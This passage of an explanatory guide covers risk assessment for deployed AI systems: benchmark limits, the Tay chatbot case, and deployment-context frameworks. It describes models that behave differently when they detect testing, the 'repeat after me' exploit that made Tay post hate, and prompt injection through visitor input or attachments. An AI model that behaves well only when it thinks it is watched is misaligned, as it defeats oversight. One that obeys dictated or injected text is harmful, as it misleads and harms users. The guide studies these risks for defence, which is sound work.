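# Assessing the Risks of the Setting in Which an AI System Is Deployed

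## What a deployment context is and what standard tests leave out

Deployment risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do in the setting where people will use it, and deciding whether to launch it there. It considers the users, the permissions and the stakes of the job. A fixed test of the underlying model leaves these out, so a system can do very well on the test and still do the job badly.

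Medical advice is a well-measured example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. When given the full scenarios, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In a trial with 1,298 members of the public, people who used one of the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. People also dropped correct suggestions from the model.

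These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well get more information from patients. But the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, so a better exam score would be poor evidence that the problem had gone away. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines the same gap in 28 deployments across education, health care and software engineering. The gap is therefore probably not unique to medicine, though these cases don't show how common it is.

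### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained network. People use a *system*, which combines the model with instructions, tools, filters, an interface and data connections. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, illustrates the difference. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact. The same weakness may cause a customer-service chatbot to make up a refund policy, or to issue a wrong refund if it has permission to act.

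The *deployment context* is who uses a system, for what purpose, with which permissions, before which audience and with what at stake. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour in use (B) as a function of the model (M), the scaffolding around it, such as its prompt, memory, tools and interface (S), and the context (C), or B = f(M, S, C). They give the example of two hypothetical clinical systems that use the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, one passes the question straight through and answers it, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference.

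Testing the scaffolding alone doesn't work either. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instruction to help users check their answers. The instruction raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's.

A *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. One example is a medical chatbot that answers before asking about other symptoms, used by people who don't know which symptoms matter. A *failure scenario* is a concrete chain of events from a cause, through the system's behaviour, to a harm. Bean and colleagues observed behaviour that could lead to one. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the second piece of advice could die. An essay from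 the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that removing hazards from one component at a time may not reduce harm, because harm tends to come from interactions between components.

*Misuse* is the use of a system, deliberate or careless, for something its makers did not intend, as when users steered Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting abuse in March 2016. The Knight essay borrows an idea from the car industry, where manufacturers must plan for "ordinary abuse" whether or not the contract forbids it. On that view, an assessor still has to consider a foreseeable use even if the terms of service ban it.

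A *standard evaluation* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, scored the same way no matter where the system will be used. Most standard evaluations are benchmarks, which pair a set of prompts with a scoring rule.

### Three limits of standard evaluations

**Standard tests cover too few situations.** *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known types of risk that the designers had defined beforehand. Just two test for wholly unforeseen behaviour. In 68%, the model receives one message and gives one reply, so these benchmarks cannot detect anything that builds up over a long conversation. Only about a third state which risks they leave out. None of the 16 benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited scored whether an answer helps the user to check it. In a clinic or a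 law office, that check may be the main safeguard against an error causing harm.

**Standard test prompts differ from real queries.** Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. On two different measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as strongly as they resembled the real queries. More seriously, a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper bound on the harm rate under another, unless there is a separate reason to think the first represents the second.

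Kaur limits the finding to ordinary traffic. The benchmark prompts might closely resemble what real attackers send, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check. Making the inputs look more realistic is not enough either. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the models did better, and the pattern of results only weakly matched the one with people.

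**Models can often tell that they are being tested**, an ability called evaluation awareness. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Researchers can measure this ability by showing a model a conversation and asking whether it came from an evaluation or from deployment. One of the questions in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone in the real world, which suggests that a likely giveaway is that nobody is relying on the answer in a test. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, increasing the number of prompts from five hundred to ten thousand won't correct the resulting error.

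### BenchRisk: 57 ways for a benchmark to mislead

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS) applies risk assessment to the benchmarks themselves. Its tool, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can lead its reader to a wrong decision, along with 196 measures that make those errors less likely or less serious.

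The team adapted a procedure that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for information security. They read the public documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and added new failure modes to their list as they found them. They used expert judgement to give each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case. Mitigations lower one or both, and a benchmark earns points for the drop in severity × likelihood.

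One failure mode, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times, which lets them tune a model to the test. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons group, restricts on-demand evaluation, which cuts the likelihood of this failure from 1 to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, earns no points for this failure mode because it has no such restriction.

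The points add up to scores out of 100 on five dimensions: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. On longevity, 24 of the 26 benchmarks scored 28 or less, mostly because academic authors publish their questions, which developers can then train on. No benchmark scored above 59 on comprehensiveness. Sixteen had no safeguard against the problem of a task being too broad for any set of prompts to reasonably cover.

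BenchRisk's scores are uncertain. When five of the co-authors separately scored the same benchmark, their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Members of the team also helped write three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate, which ranked first. The team expects that the order in which it read the benchmarks biased the results. So the list of failure modes is probably more useful than the ranking.

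Someone choosing a model for one use, such as answering tenants' questions for a housing association, can check any published score against that list. They can ask whether the benchmark states its scope, whether that scope includes tenants' questions, and whether the developer could have trained on the answers. A good average across the five dimensions offers little reassurance if the benchmark didn't test the intended use.

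Public scores can weed out the clearly bad candidates. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on the prompts from five safety benchmarks and scored the answers to each prompt set with every benchmark's scoring method. The safest model and two of the least safe kept roughly the same rank throughout. Models in the middle of the ranking moved a lot, and the three least stable had all been fine-tuned for a special field. A finance model shifted across nine rank positions depending on the combination of prompts and scoring method. This is a problem for buyers with one use in mind, who are likely to be comparing specialised models.

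### Proposals to count severity and likelihood

A pass rate treats all failures as equally bad and all requests as equally common. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Their proposal starts by multiplying the failure rate by how common the request is in real use. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, refused similar shares of the sexual-content requests (82.6%) and the violence and extremism requests (84.7%) in one benchmark. But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions, sexual content was much more common (5.93%) than violence or extremism (0.79%). The expected failure rate is therefore about one in 100 of all queries for sexual content and one in 800 for violence or extremism.

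The next step is to multiply by severity:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity

Here "prevalence" also includes how many queries the system receives and how often a failure leads to an actual loss. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright claims against a platform with 1,000 daily users would cost roughly $10,000 a year at a typical damages award. Awards in their data run from a few hundred dollars to nearly $3 million, so the same calculation could give $100 or $1 million. They present the calculation as an order-of-magnitude exercise.

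The method multiplies a failure rate from benchmark prompts by a prevalence from real ones, so the result is right only if the model fails equally often on both. Kaur's comparison gives reason to doubt that it does. WildChat's mix of requests also differs from a bank's or a hospital's, so a deployer can use the same formula but needs its own numbers.

Other 2026 benchmarks include severity in their scores but not likelihood. *SciHazard* (2026), which covers dangerous scientific requests, rates the hazard of each question from 1 to 5 and multiplies it by a factor for how usable and novel the model's answer is. A refusal scores zero. A complete and novel answer to a level-2 question scores 2, which is higher than the 1.25 for a vague answer to a level-5 question. *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models on images and text together, grades severity from 0 to 10 by the worst consequence of the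 request, and grades of 7 or higher are for death or catastrophe. GPT-4o assigns the grades, and Yu and colleagues are wary of severity labels that a language model assigns without further justification.

### The case for standard tests

Standard evaluations are still useful. They take less effort to run, since a benchmark needs no new participants for each model, whereas Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors and 1,298 participants to test three models. They are also repeatable, so a developer can see whether an update made a model perform worse. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a compromise between stability and realism, in which about 65% of the test set stays fixed from one round to the next and the rest changes with the field.

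Standard tests also allow comparison between models, provided that everyone uses the same scoring method. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the same answers to one prompt set had an unsafe rate of 97% under the set's own scorer and about 12% under another benchmark's.

The best argument for standard tests is that they can target rare dangers on purpose. Self-harm came up in about one in 2,000 WildChat queries, so an evaluator would have to go through about 200,000 queries to find 100 such requests, whereas a benchmark designer can just write them. The unrealistic mix of prompts helps here because it makes a rare situation common enough to measure.

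If a model fails on a share p of test prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur works this out for AdvBench's 520 prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all of them only 0.5% of the time, so a perfect result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. The chance of a perfect result rises to 59% at a failure rate of 0.1% and 95% at 0.01%, so it is almost no evidence against rates that low. In practice the evidence is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates and so aren't independent.

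### The steps of an assessment

An assessment can use standard evaluations as one source of evidence among several. The steps of the whole cycle are below, in an order close to the one that Singapore AISI recommends.

1. **Describe** the setting: who will use the system, for what, with which permissions, before which audience and with what at stake.
2. **Find failures** that need no attacker, by tracing how ordinary use could end in harm.
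3. **Find misuse**, by asking who might turn the system to another purpose and what they would gain.
4. **Test** the complete system against those scenarios, with its real tools and filters in place.
5. **Estimate** how often each failure would happen in use and how bad it would be.
6. **Decide** whether to launch, for whom, and under what limits.
7. **Monitor** the system in use for failures that the tests missed and for changes in what people do with it.
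8. **Revise** the description, and repeat whichever steps it affects, when the model, the tools, the users or the stakes change.

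## What happened to Microsoft's Tay and what could have been foreseen

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft had tested Tay before launch, so the case is useful for examining what those tests left out. Tay probably did not learn most of the worst messages from its users, although that is the usual explanation, and this affects what a better assessment would have looked for.

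### The week of 23 to 30 March

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Tay told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on selfies, and that a Microsoft researcher who worked on it called it entertainment. Anyone on Twitter could write to Tay, and its replies were public.

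The Nigerian site TechCabal, in *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), put Tay's first tweet at 1:14 pm, which would be 8:14 am in New York. According to Know Your Meme, someone posted about Tay at about 2 pm New York time on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. Users there started sending Tay messages about Hitler and sharing screenshots of the answers. By the end of the day, Tay had denied the Holocaust, said Hitler was right, and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer and a target of the Gamergate online harassment campaign.

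Just past midnight, Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. In a report carried by Zeus News (2016), James Vincent of The Verge found more than 96,000 tweets on the account. Neff and Nagy give a count of about 93,000 as of the end of April, perhaps because Microsoft had deleted some. The higher figure is an average of 100 tweets a minute.

Microsoft first blamed a "coordinated effort" by some users. On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing that this could happen, but also said that a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Microsoft would keep Tay offline until it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

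Tay came back online by accident five days later. It repeated "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and Fortune (2016) reported that this swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. According to Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016), Tay had tweeted at itself and then kept replying to itself. The repeated sentence reads like a canned response to users who write too quickly, so each copy probably triggered the next. Tay sent a few thousand tweets before Microsoft took it down again within minutes. Microsoft told The Independent (*TayTweets*) and other outlets that it had "inadvertently activated" the bot during testing, so this second failure happened without an attacker, because a test could reach the live account.

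### What Microsoft had tested

Lee's post mentions filters, user studies with diverse groups, and stress tests under a variety of conditions. The stated aim of the stress tests was to make talking to Tay a positive experience. That is sensible for an entertainment product, but it is different from finding out what a hostile stranger could make the product do. People in a user study usually have no crowd to impress and nothing to gain from embarrassing the company.

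Lee wrote that Microsoft's team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) recounts that Tay had prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner in a police chokehold. Tay also had a stock reply about Gamergate, which staff may have added during the day, but it still insulted Quinn. Prepared answers only work for the subjects and wordings that somebody has thought of.

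Tay's developers let it post 100 tweets a minute from a public account without anyone checking them first. A news report in the AI Incident Database contrasts Tay with M, Facebook's assistant at the time, where people made the final decision on what it told users.

### Why XiaoIce was weak evidence

Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because it had been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014, and Tay used the same technology. In his apology, Lee cited XiaoIce's popularity there.

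Its popularity is hard to establish. Lee wrote of 40 million people, and NPR (2016) attributed the same number of users to Microsoft, but some press coverage gave 40 million as the number of conversations. On the day of Tay's launch, Fortune (2016) reported 15 million users, while Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. If their conversation count is even roughly right, 40 million is far too low for conversations and more likely refers to users.

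It doesn't matter much which number is right. Ten billion conversations can be good evidence of how a chatbot handles the people who had them, but they are poor evidence of how it will handle a different group who want different things from it.

The settings differed in at least three ways that bear on abuse:

- **Audience.** XiaoIce operated mainly on Weibo and WeChat, and Neff and Nagy describe the Chinese networks as less public. An offensive reply in a private chat reaches one person. On Twitter, Tay's replies carried Microsoft's name to anyone who looked, which is what made them worth provoking.
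- **Use.** People turned to XiaoIce for playful conversation, or when they had lost a job or had a broken heart. Someone looking for comfort is unlikely to spend the evening hunting for a way to make the bot praise Hitler.
- **Limits on speech.** New America notes that free speech is more restricted in China. Users there had more to lose by making a bot say something forbidden, and this protection came from the setting and did not travel with the software.

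Neff and Nagy treat Tay and XiaoIce as functionally similar code that produced opposite results. In the terms of Vishwarupe and colleagues, Microsoft changed the context and kept much of the rest. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how much code the two bots shared, or whether XiaoIce had the feature that caused most of Tay's trouble.

### Did Tay learn the abuse, or repeat it?

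In the common account, Tay picked up the language of the tweets people sent it and became hateful because trolls sent it hateful ones. The Future of Life Institute (2016) wrote that Tay at first repeated what the trolls wrote and before long had "learned" to say such things without a human goading it. Microsoft had encouraged this reading. It promised in its publicity that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and in its first statement after the shutdown it described Tay as a machine-learning project, some of whose responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

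Russell Cameron Thomas, then a PhD student in computational social science, proposed a different explanation on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Thomas went through the tweets and the 4chan threads and put the events in order:

1. The first /pol/ thread began at 11:00. For hours its users trolled Tay more or less at random. They got some laughs, but Tay did not turn into a source of abuse.
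2. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on an undocumented command. If a message said "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever text came next.
3. At 16:55 someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example to prove that the trick worked.

Thomas gives no time zone. If the times are Pacific, the 11:00 thread matches Know Your Meme's 2 pm, and the discovery came at about 7:50 pm in New York. By then Tay had been running for more than eleven hours and would run for a little over four more.

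Thomas first claimed that the dictated text also entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse it later. Thomas withdrew the claim in an update to the same post after finding no evidence that Tay had reused the text. As far as Thomas could tell, Tay only repeated it on command, and trolls then circulated screenshots.

Davi Ottenheimer reached the same view in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), after going through what his post describes as tens of thousands of tweets. Users had almost always dictated the objectionable ones, and would then hide the request by cropping the screenshot to show only Tay's last message. Vincent searched the account separately and also found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had told Tay to repeat.

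None of the three published a count, and Ottenheimer posted a small sample and notes that it was not random. But cropped screenshots would make dictated tweets look spontaneous, so the press coverage probably overstated how much Tay had learned. Lee's references to "a vulnerability" and a "specific attack" also fit a single exploit better than gradual learning.

#### The replies nobody dictated

Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive tweets. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and accepted that nobody had used the "repeat after me" command. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Vincent also found a transphobic remark about Caitlyn Jenner that no user had asked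 Tay to repeat.

These replies show that Tay had some other source of offensive text, but not that the source was that day's conversations. Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *TayAndYou* (2016) that the training data was already toxic before the launch. One of Tay's wittier replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and Merity expected many of the replies that drew attention, clever or offensive, to be near-copies of old tweets. On this view, Tay may not have learned anything from its users.

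Neff and Nagy describe XiaoIce and Tay as storing past conversations, searching them and ranking possible answers. A bot that works like this can post something vile because a stranger once wrote it in reply to a similar question. It would also contradict itself, as Tay did when, within 15 hours, it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and posted "i love feminism now". An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, called it a search engine, but this is weak evidence because nobody can check who wrote the comment.

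Users could also get offensive replies from Tay by sending it photographs. Tay captioned the pictures, and Merity points out that it drew on a small number of stock remarks about faces. A user could send a picture of Hitler and get a compliment in reply, without having taught Tay the remark or dictated it.

#### What remains unknown

Microsoft never published a technical account of Tay. It declined to tell NPR how the algorithm was written and described the training material only as public data that it had cleaned and filtered. So outsiders don't know whether Tay updated itself during those 16 hours, how many of its tweets were offensive, or whether anyone on the team knew about the command before launch.

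Microsoft could probably determine from its logs whether Tay learned abuse from its attackers. If it did, abuse that users had not dictated should have become more common through the day and should have reused phrases that people first sent Tay that day. If the abuse came from the training data, it should have appeared from the first hour and matched older tweets.

The origin of the command is also uncertain. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that it came from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot whose rules anyone could copy. Ottenheimer was wrong to call this scientific proof. In the version of ALICE that Thomas tried, "repeat this" made the bot echo the user, but "repeat after me" produced only three dots. A developer could have written such a rule from scratch in a few minutes, perhaps to test the display. Thomas's post lists reasons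 for caution, including having no access to Tay's code.

### The dispute over foresight

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, make the most developed case that Microsoft should have foreseen what happened to Tay. They argue that software that changes itself in response to the public is always vulnerable in this way, because its developers can't know what it will become. Developers should therefore expect it to behave in ways they haven't predicted, and guard against this before release. Microsoft took Tay down only after it had become abusive, when the harm was already done.

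They say that, at a minimum, people should have monitored Tay, especially in the first 24 hours. They believe the public would then have seen none of the offensive output. The attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded and would probably have concluded that Tay was immune.

The argument depends on Tay having learned from its users. If most of the worst tweets came from a fixed command, the unpredictability of learning software had little to do with them. Thomas thinks the root cause was an ordinary failure of quality control, and that a review of the bot's rules should have removed the command. Reviewers could have found it without predicting how trolls would behave.

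The recommendation to have people check the output holds despite this objection, because a reviewer can stop a hateful tweet without knowing where it came from. Reading 100 tweets a minute, at five seconds each, would have taken nine people at a time. Microsoft could have afforded that for a day, or it could have slowed Tay down. Reviewers would still have missed some tweets, and a reply such as "It was made up" looks harmless without the question. "None" is therefore too strong, but reviewers would probably have caught the dictated slogans.

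Lee replies that a company can't fully predict how people will misuse an interactive system without learning from mistakes. This argument has some merit. The AI researcher Alex Champandard told Popular Science, in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, that people can get most bots that reply to them to produce incendiary tweets, and that the bots' owners can't control this. On that view, Microsoft was unlucky that its bot was the one everyone noticed.

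But Champandard's point also counts against Lee. If most reply bots can be abused in this way, a company launching one should assume that its own can be. Lee's argument conflates two predictions. Nobody could have predicted that a particular user would type "repeat after me" at 16:50 and that 4chan would have the instructions five minutes later. The other prediction is that some people would try to make a famous company's bot say something vile in public and would share any method that worked. An assessor needs only this second prediction to justify checking the output.

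#### Bots that had already gone wrong

Many of Tay's critics spoke up only after it had failed, when it was easy to say the failure was predictable. For example, the computer scientist Kris Hammond told the Associated Press, "I can't believe they didn't see this coming" (*Microsoft kills 'inappropriate' AI chatbot that learned too much online*, Los Angeles Times, 2016). Earlier incidents are better evidence of what Microsoft could have foreseen, since anyone there could have looked them up before the launch. A Washington Post article that NDTV republished collects several.

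The closest precedent for Tay was a 2015 Coca-Cola campaign that turned unkind tweets into cheerful pictures made of text, which the company's account published automatically. A writer at the news site Gawker noticed that the account would post a fourteen-word white supremacist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that fed the campaign passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola published several before it stopped. Tay had the same weakness a year later. A well-known brand's account would post text that a stranger had chosen, and one user had Tay repeat the same fourteen words.

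The common account of Tay has a precedent too. Anthony Garvan's 2014 game *Bot or Not?* paired players with either a person or a bot, and the bot reused phrases from earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, a handful of people spammed it with racist messages. Garvan later typed "Hi!" and got a racial slur back. He removed the slurs and changed the game to discourage people from putting them back.

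Toxic training data had caused problems for IBM's Watson, which picked up profanity after a researcher gave it all of Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written slang. IBM's team had to remove the dictionary.

Microsoft also had an incident of its own in December 2007, when it shut down an automated Santa Claus that chatted with children on its messaging service (Mintz, 2007, *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa*). A reader of the technology site The Register had complained about a chat between Santa and the reader's underage nieces. When The Register tried it, Santa brought up oral sex in response to "Eat it" and returned an insult almost word for word, according to Consumerist's *Microsoft Releases Dirty Santa Chatbot On Unsuspecting Children!* Microsoft removed the language from Santa's script, a fix for one phrase. It's unclear whether the people who built Tay about eight years later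 knew anything about the incident.

At least one chatbot maintainer had apparently already seen users try "repeat after me", the exact phrase used in the attack on Tay, and had blocked it. One version of the ALICE rules that Thomas found online contains an entry for the phrase, with a scripted answer that asks the user to have a conversation and not play word games. The file derives from a 2001 release, though Thomas does not establish when someone wrote that line. A 2001 study, which Neff and Nagy cite, found that chatbot users tended to be rude and to dominate the bot.

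These cases show that such abuse was possible, but not how common it was. Many Twitter bots presumably ran for years without anyone bothering them. But Tay was an unusually attractive target, with a large company behind it, heavy publicity and an open invitation to teach it things. At its volume, even one offensive reply in a thousand would have meant 96 in a day. Lee is right that Microsoft could not have predicted everything, but the general kind of attack was foreseeable, and I think a serious attempt within the first week was close to certain.

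### What an assessment in March 2016 could have listed

Hobbyists who ran Twitter bots already used simple safeguards. Boing Boing (2016) quotes Sarah Jeong's interviews with several of them for the news site Motherboard. Rob Dubbin's bot, Olivia Taters, replied only to people who followed it, and he kept adjusting its filter and deleted offensive tweets by hand. Dubbin was astonished by how much Tay tweeted, since nobody could supervise it that way at such a rate.

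Hammond's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (MIT Technology Review) lists similar fixes: banned terms, no learning from a single user, no public use of newly learned text, and a human moderator. Hammond also objects that none of them would have given Tay any understanding of what it was saying. That's true, but a developer can launch a bot that doesn't understand history, provided the fixes make its worst outputs rare and short-lived.

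Each measure has drawbacks. A list of banned words would have missed the Holocaust reply, which contained none. Such lists also block innocent text. One open-source list for bots blocked the word "Pakistan" because it begins with a slur. Without fresh text, Tay could not have discussed the day's news. Slowing Tay down would have made it less fun and given Microsoft less data. These drawbacks seem small for a first day, and Microsoft could have relaxed the limits as it learned how people behaved.

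| What an assessor could have listed | Reason to expect it before launch | Cheap measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers dictate text that Tay posts | Coca-Cola's campaign, 2015 | Review every built-in command and remove those that echo users |
| Users teach Tay abusive phrases | *Bot or Not?*, 2014 | Keep newly learned text out of public replies until staff approve it |
| Old training text contains abuse | Watson and Urban Dictionary | Filter the training data and the replies |
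| Tay compliments an offensive photo | Stock captions that fit almost any face | Switch off public photo comments at launch |
| Tay insults people who never contacted it | Twitter's record of harassment | Reply only to followers and block attacks on named people |
| Abuse spreads faster than staff can react | Automatic public replies to anyone | Cap the hourly rate and have people approve tweets on the first day |
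| A test version posts to the public | Testing continues after launch | Use a separate test account and block replies to itself |

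## Describing the setting before looking for risks

Most of the failures an assessor could have listed for Tay followed from plain facts about its setting that Microsoft knew before launch, such as that it would reply to strangers in public without review. An assessor who writes such facts down in one place before anyone discusses risks is less likely to overlook what follows from them.

### What to record

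Suppose that a retailer wants to launch a refund agent, meaning a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. (The example is invented.) The agent will hold 50,000 conversations a day, read customers' messages and attachments, and refund up to $200 without approval. A first description might look like this:

| What to record | Why it changes the risk | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users and bystanders | People differ in what they know and want, and some bear the harm without ever using the system | Customers, some of them upset or writing in a second language; people whose details appear in an attachment |
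| Purpose and likely other uses | Users bring requests that nobody tested | Deciding on refunds; customers will also ask whether a faulty heater is safe |
| What it can read and do | Reading lets in text from strangers, and permissions set the worst that a mistake can do | Reads messages, photos, documents and order histories; refunds up to $200 |
| Whether it learns from users | One user's abuse can reach the next user | No, each conversation starts afresh |
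| Who sees the output | An audience makes a bad reply more costly and more fun to provoke | One customer, who can post a screenshot |
| Volume | Rare failures become daily ones | 50,000 conversations a day |
| Human checks | A person can stop an error only if they see it in time | Staff approve refunds above $200 and read 500 conversations the next day |
| Whether errors can be undone | A reversible error leaves time to notice it | The retailer can pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it rarely gets money back |
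| Who gains if it fails | People try harder when there is something to win | Customers who want money they aren't owed, and organised fraudsters |

Some of these entries matter most in combination. The $200 limit applies to each refund, so it does not cap total losses. If the agent gave one $200 refund in every conversation, it could pay out $10 million in a day, though this is very unlikely. The table makes it easy to see that the retailer has not set a daily limit for each customer or for the agent as a whole.

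Volume also weakens the human check. A failure that affects one conversation in 10,000 would happen about five times a day. Staff who read a random 1% of conversations would see one every 20 days on average, and about 100 would happen in that time.

The last row is incomplete because the retailer also gains when the agent wrongly refuses a valid claim. The retailer keeps the money, and some customers will give up without complaining. An assessor should expect the retailer to notice fraud much sooner than wrongful refusals, because fraud shows up in the accounts as a loss and wrongful refusals look like savings.

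The answer about learning could also change even if the agent's permissions stay the same. If the retailer later trains a new version on old conversations, what customers say will start to affect how the agent treats other customers.

### Three ways to draw up a description

#### The operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving cars use an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that can drive itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in bad weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes the same kind of description for AI systems in general. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

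Khlaaf's version has five categories:

- the application domain, such as health or finance
- the users and other people involved, including those whom the data describe
- the "vector", or the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, disability and language
- the assets at stake, such as data and money

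The assessor works through combinations of these and fills in every category for each hazard, even where a category seems irrelevant. In one of Khlaaf's examples, someone uses a skin-cancer classifier on non-white skin, but its training data don't properly represent some groups. The likely effect is a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, the second most serious of four severity levels and the second most frequent of five frequency levels. The team then adds safeguards and rates the hazard again, repeating this until the remaining risk is acceptable. Khlaaf leaves open how to work out the frequency, which is harder to rate than the severity.

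Applying the categories to the refund agent shows that the retailer's table is missing a row for protected characteristics. If the agent understands fluent English better, it might refuse more valid claims from people who write in a second language. The table lists these customers but not the risk that the agent could treat them worse.

Khlaaf also warns that a vague role for the "human in the loop" hides risk, and borrows a list of nine roles such a person can have, including correcting errors and being a "warm body". The retailer's staff who approve large refunds can correct a mistake before it costs anything, but those who read conversations the next day can only find out about it.

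The five categories leave out volume and who would gain from a failure, so a deployer has to add these. The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because a car's sensors can often detect rain, but a refund agent may not detect that a complaint about a heater has turned into a question about a fire hazard. Its designers may be unable to keep it within the domain even if they have defined the boundary in writing.

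#### Starting from the use

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) start with what someone wants the model to do, because a false summary of a film review for personal use does little damage, while a false summary of a legal contract may do a lot.

The IBM team separates the general field (hiring) from the specific use (analysing videos of job interviews) and from the context, which includes who interacts with the model and where its output goes. A panel of five AI risk researchers, including one co-author, considered five risks and listed 14 conditions under which one of those risks might apply. The team turned the conditions into questions. A product owner can answer the first questionnaire when defining the use. Data scientists answer two more, one when the organisation acquires a model and one when it puts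 the model to that use.

Their example is a question-answering agent in a tourist attraction's visitor centre. Visitors write the input, can see the output, and may be malicious. These conditions create a risk of *prompt injection*, in which someone uses the input to override the system's instructions. The refund agent would be flagged for the same risk before the retailer had chosen a model. Attachments increase that risk, because a customer may forward a document that somebody else wrote.

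If a model's documentation has nothing about whether the developer screened the training data for toxic content, Piorkowski and colleagues would still flag toxic output as a risk, since there is no evidence against it. This is a sensible default, but it will produce long lists for poorly documented models, and people then have to decide which flags matter.

The approach saves work when an organisation uses one model for several purposes, because the model's own weaknesses stay the same and only the use and context must be assessed again. But a questionnaire can identify only the risks its writers included. The team also excludes effects on jobs and communities, which need a different method.

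#### CIRCLE

Some concerns have no obvious measure. For example, parents may worry that a chatbot will make children lazy, but no benchmark measures that. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper for the 2026 Intelligent Systems Conference, describes a way to turn such a concern into a *construct*, a named idea that evaluators can't observe directly but can measure through its signs.

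The framework's name comes from its six stages. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate them with a chatbot for schools:

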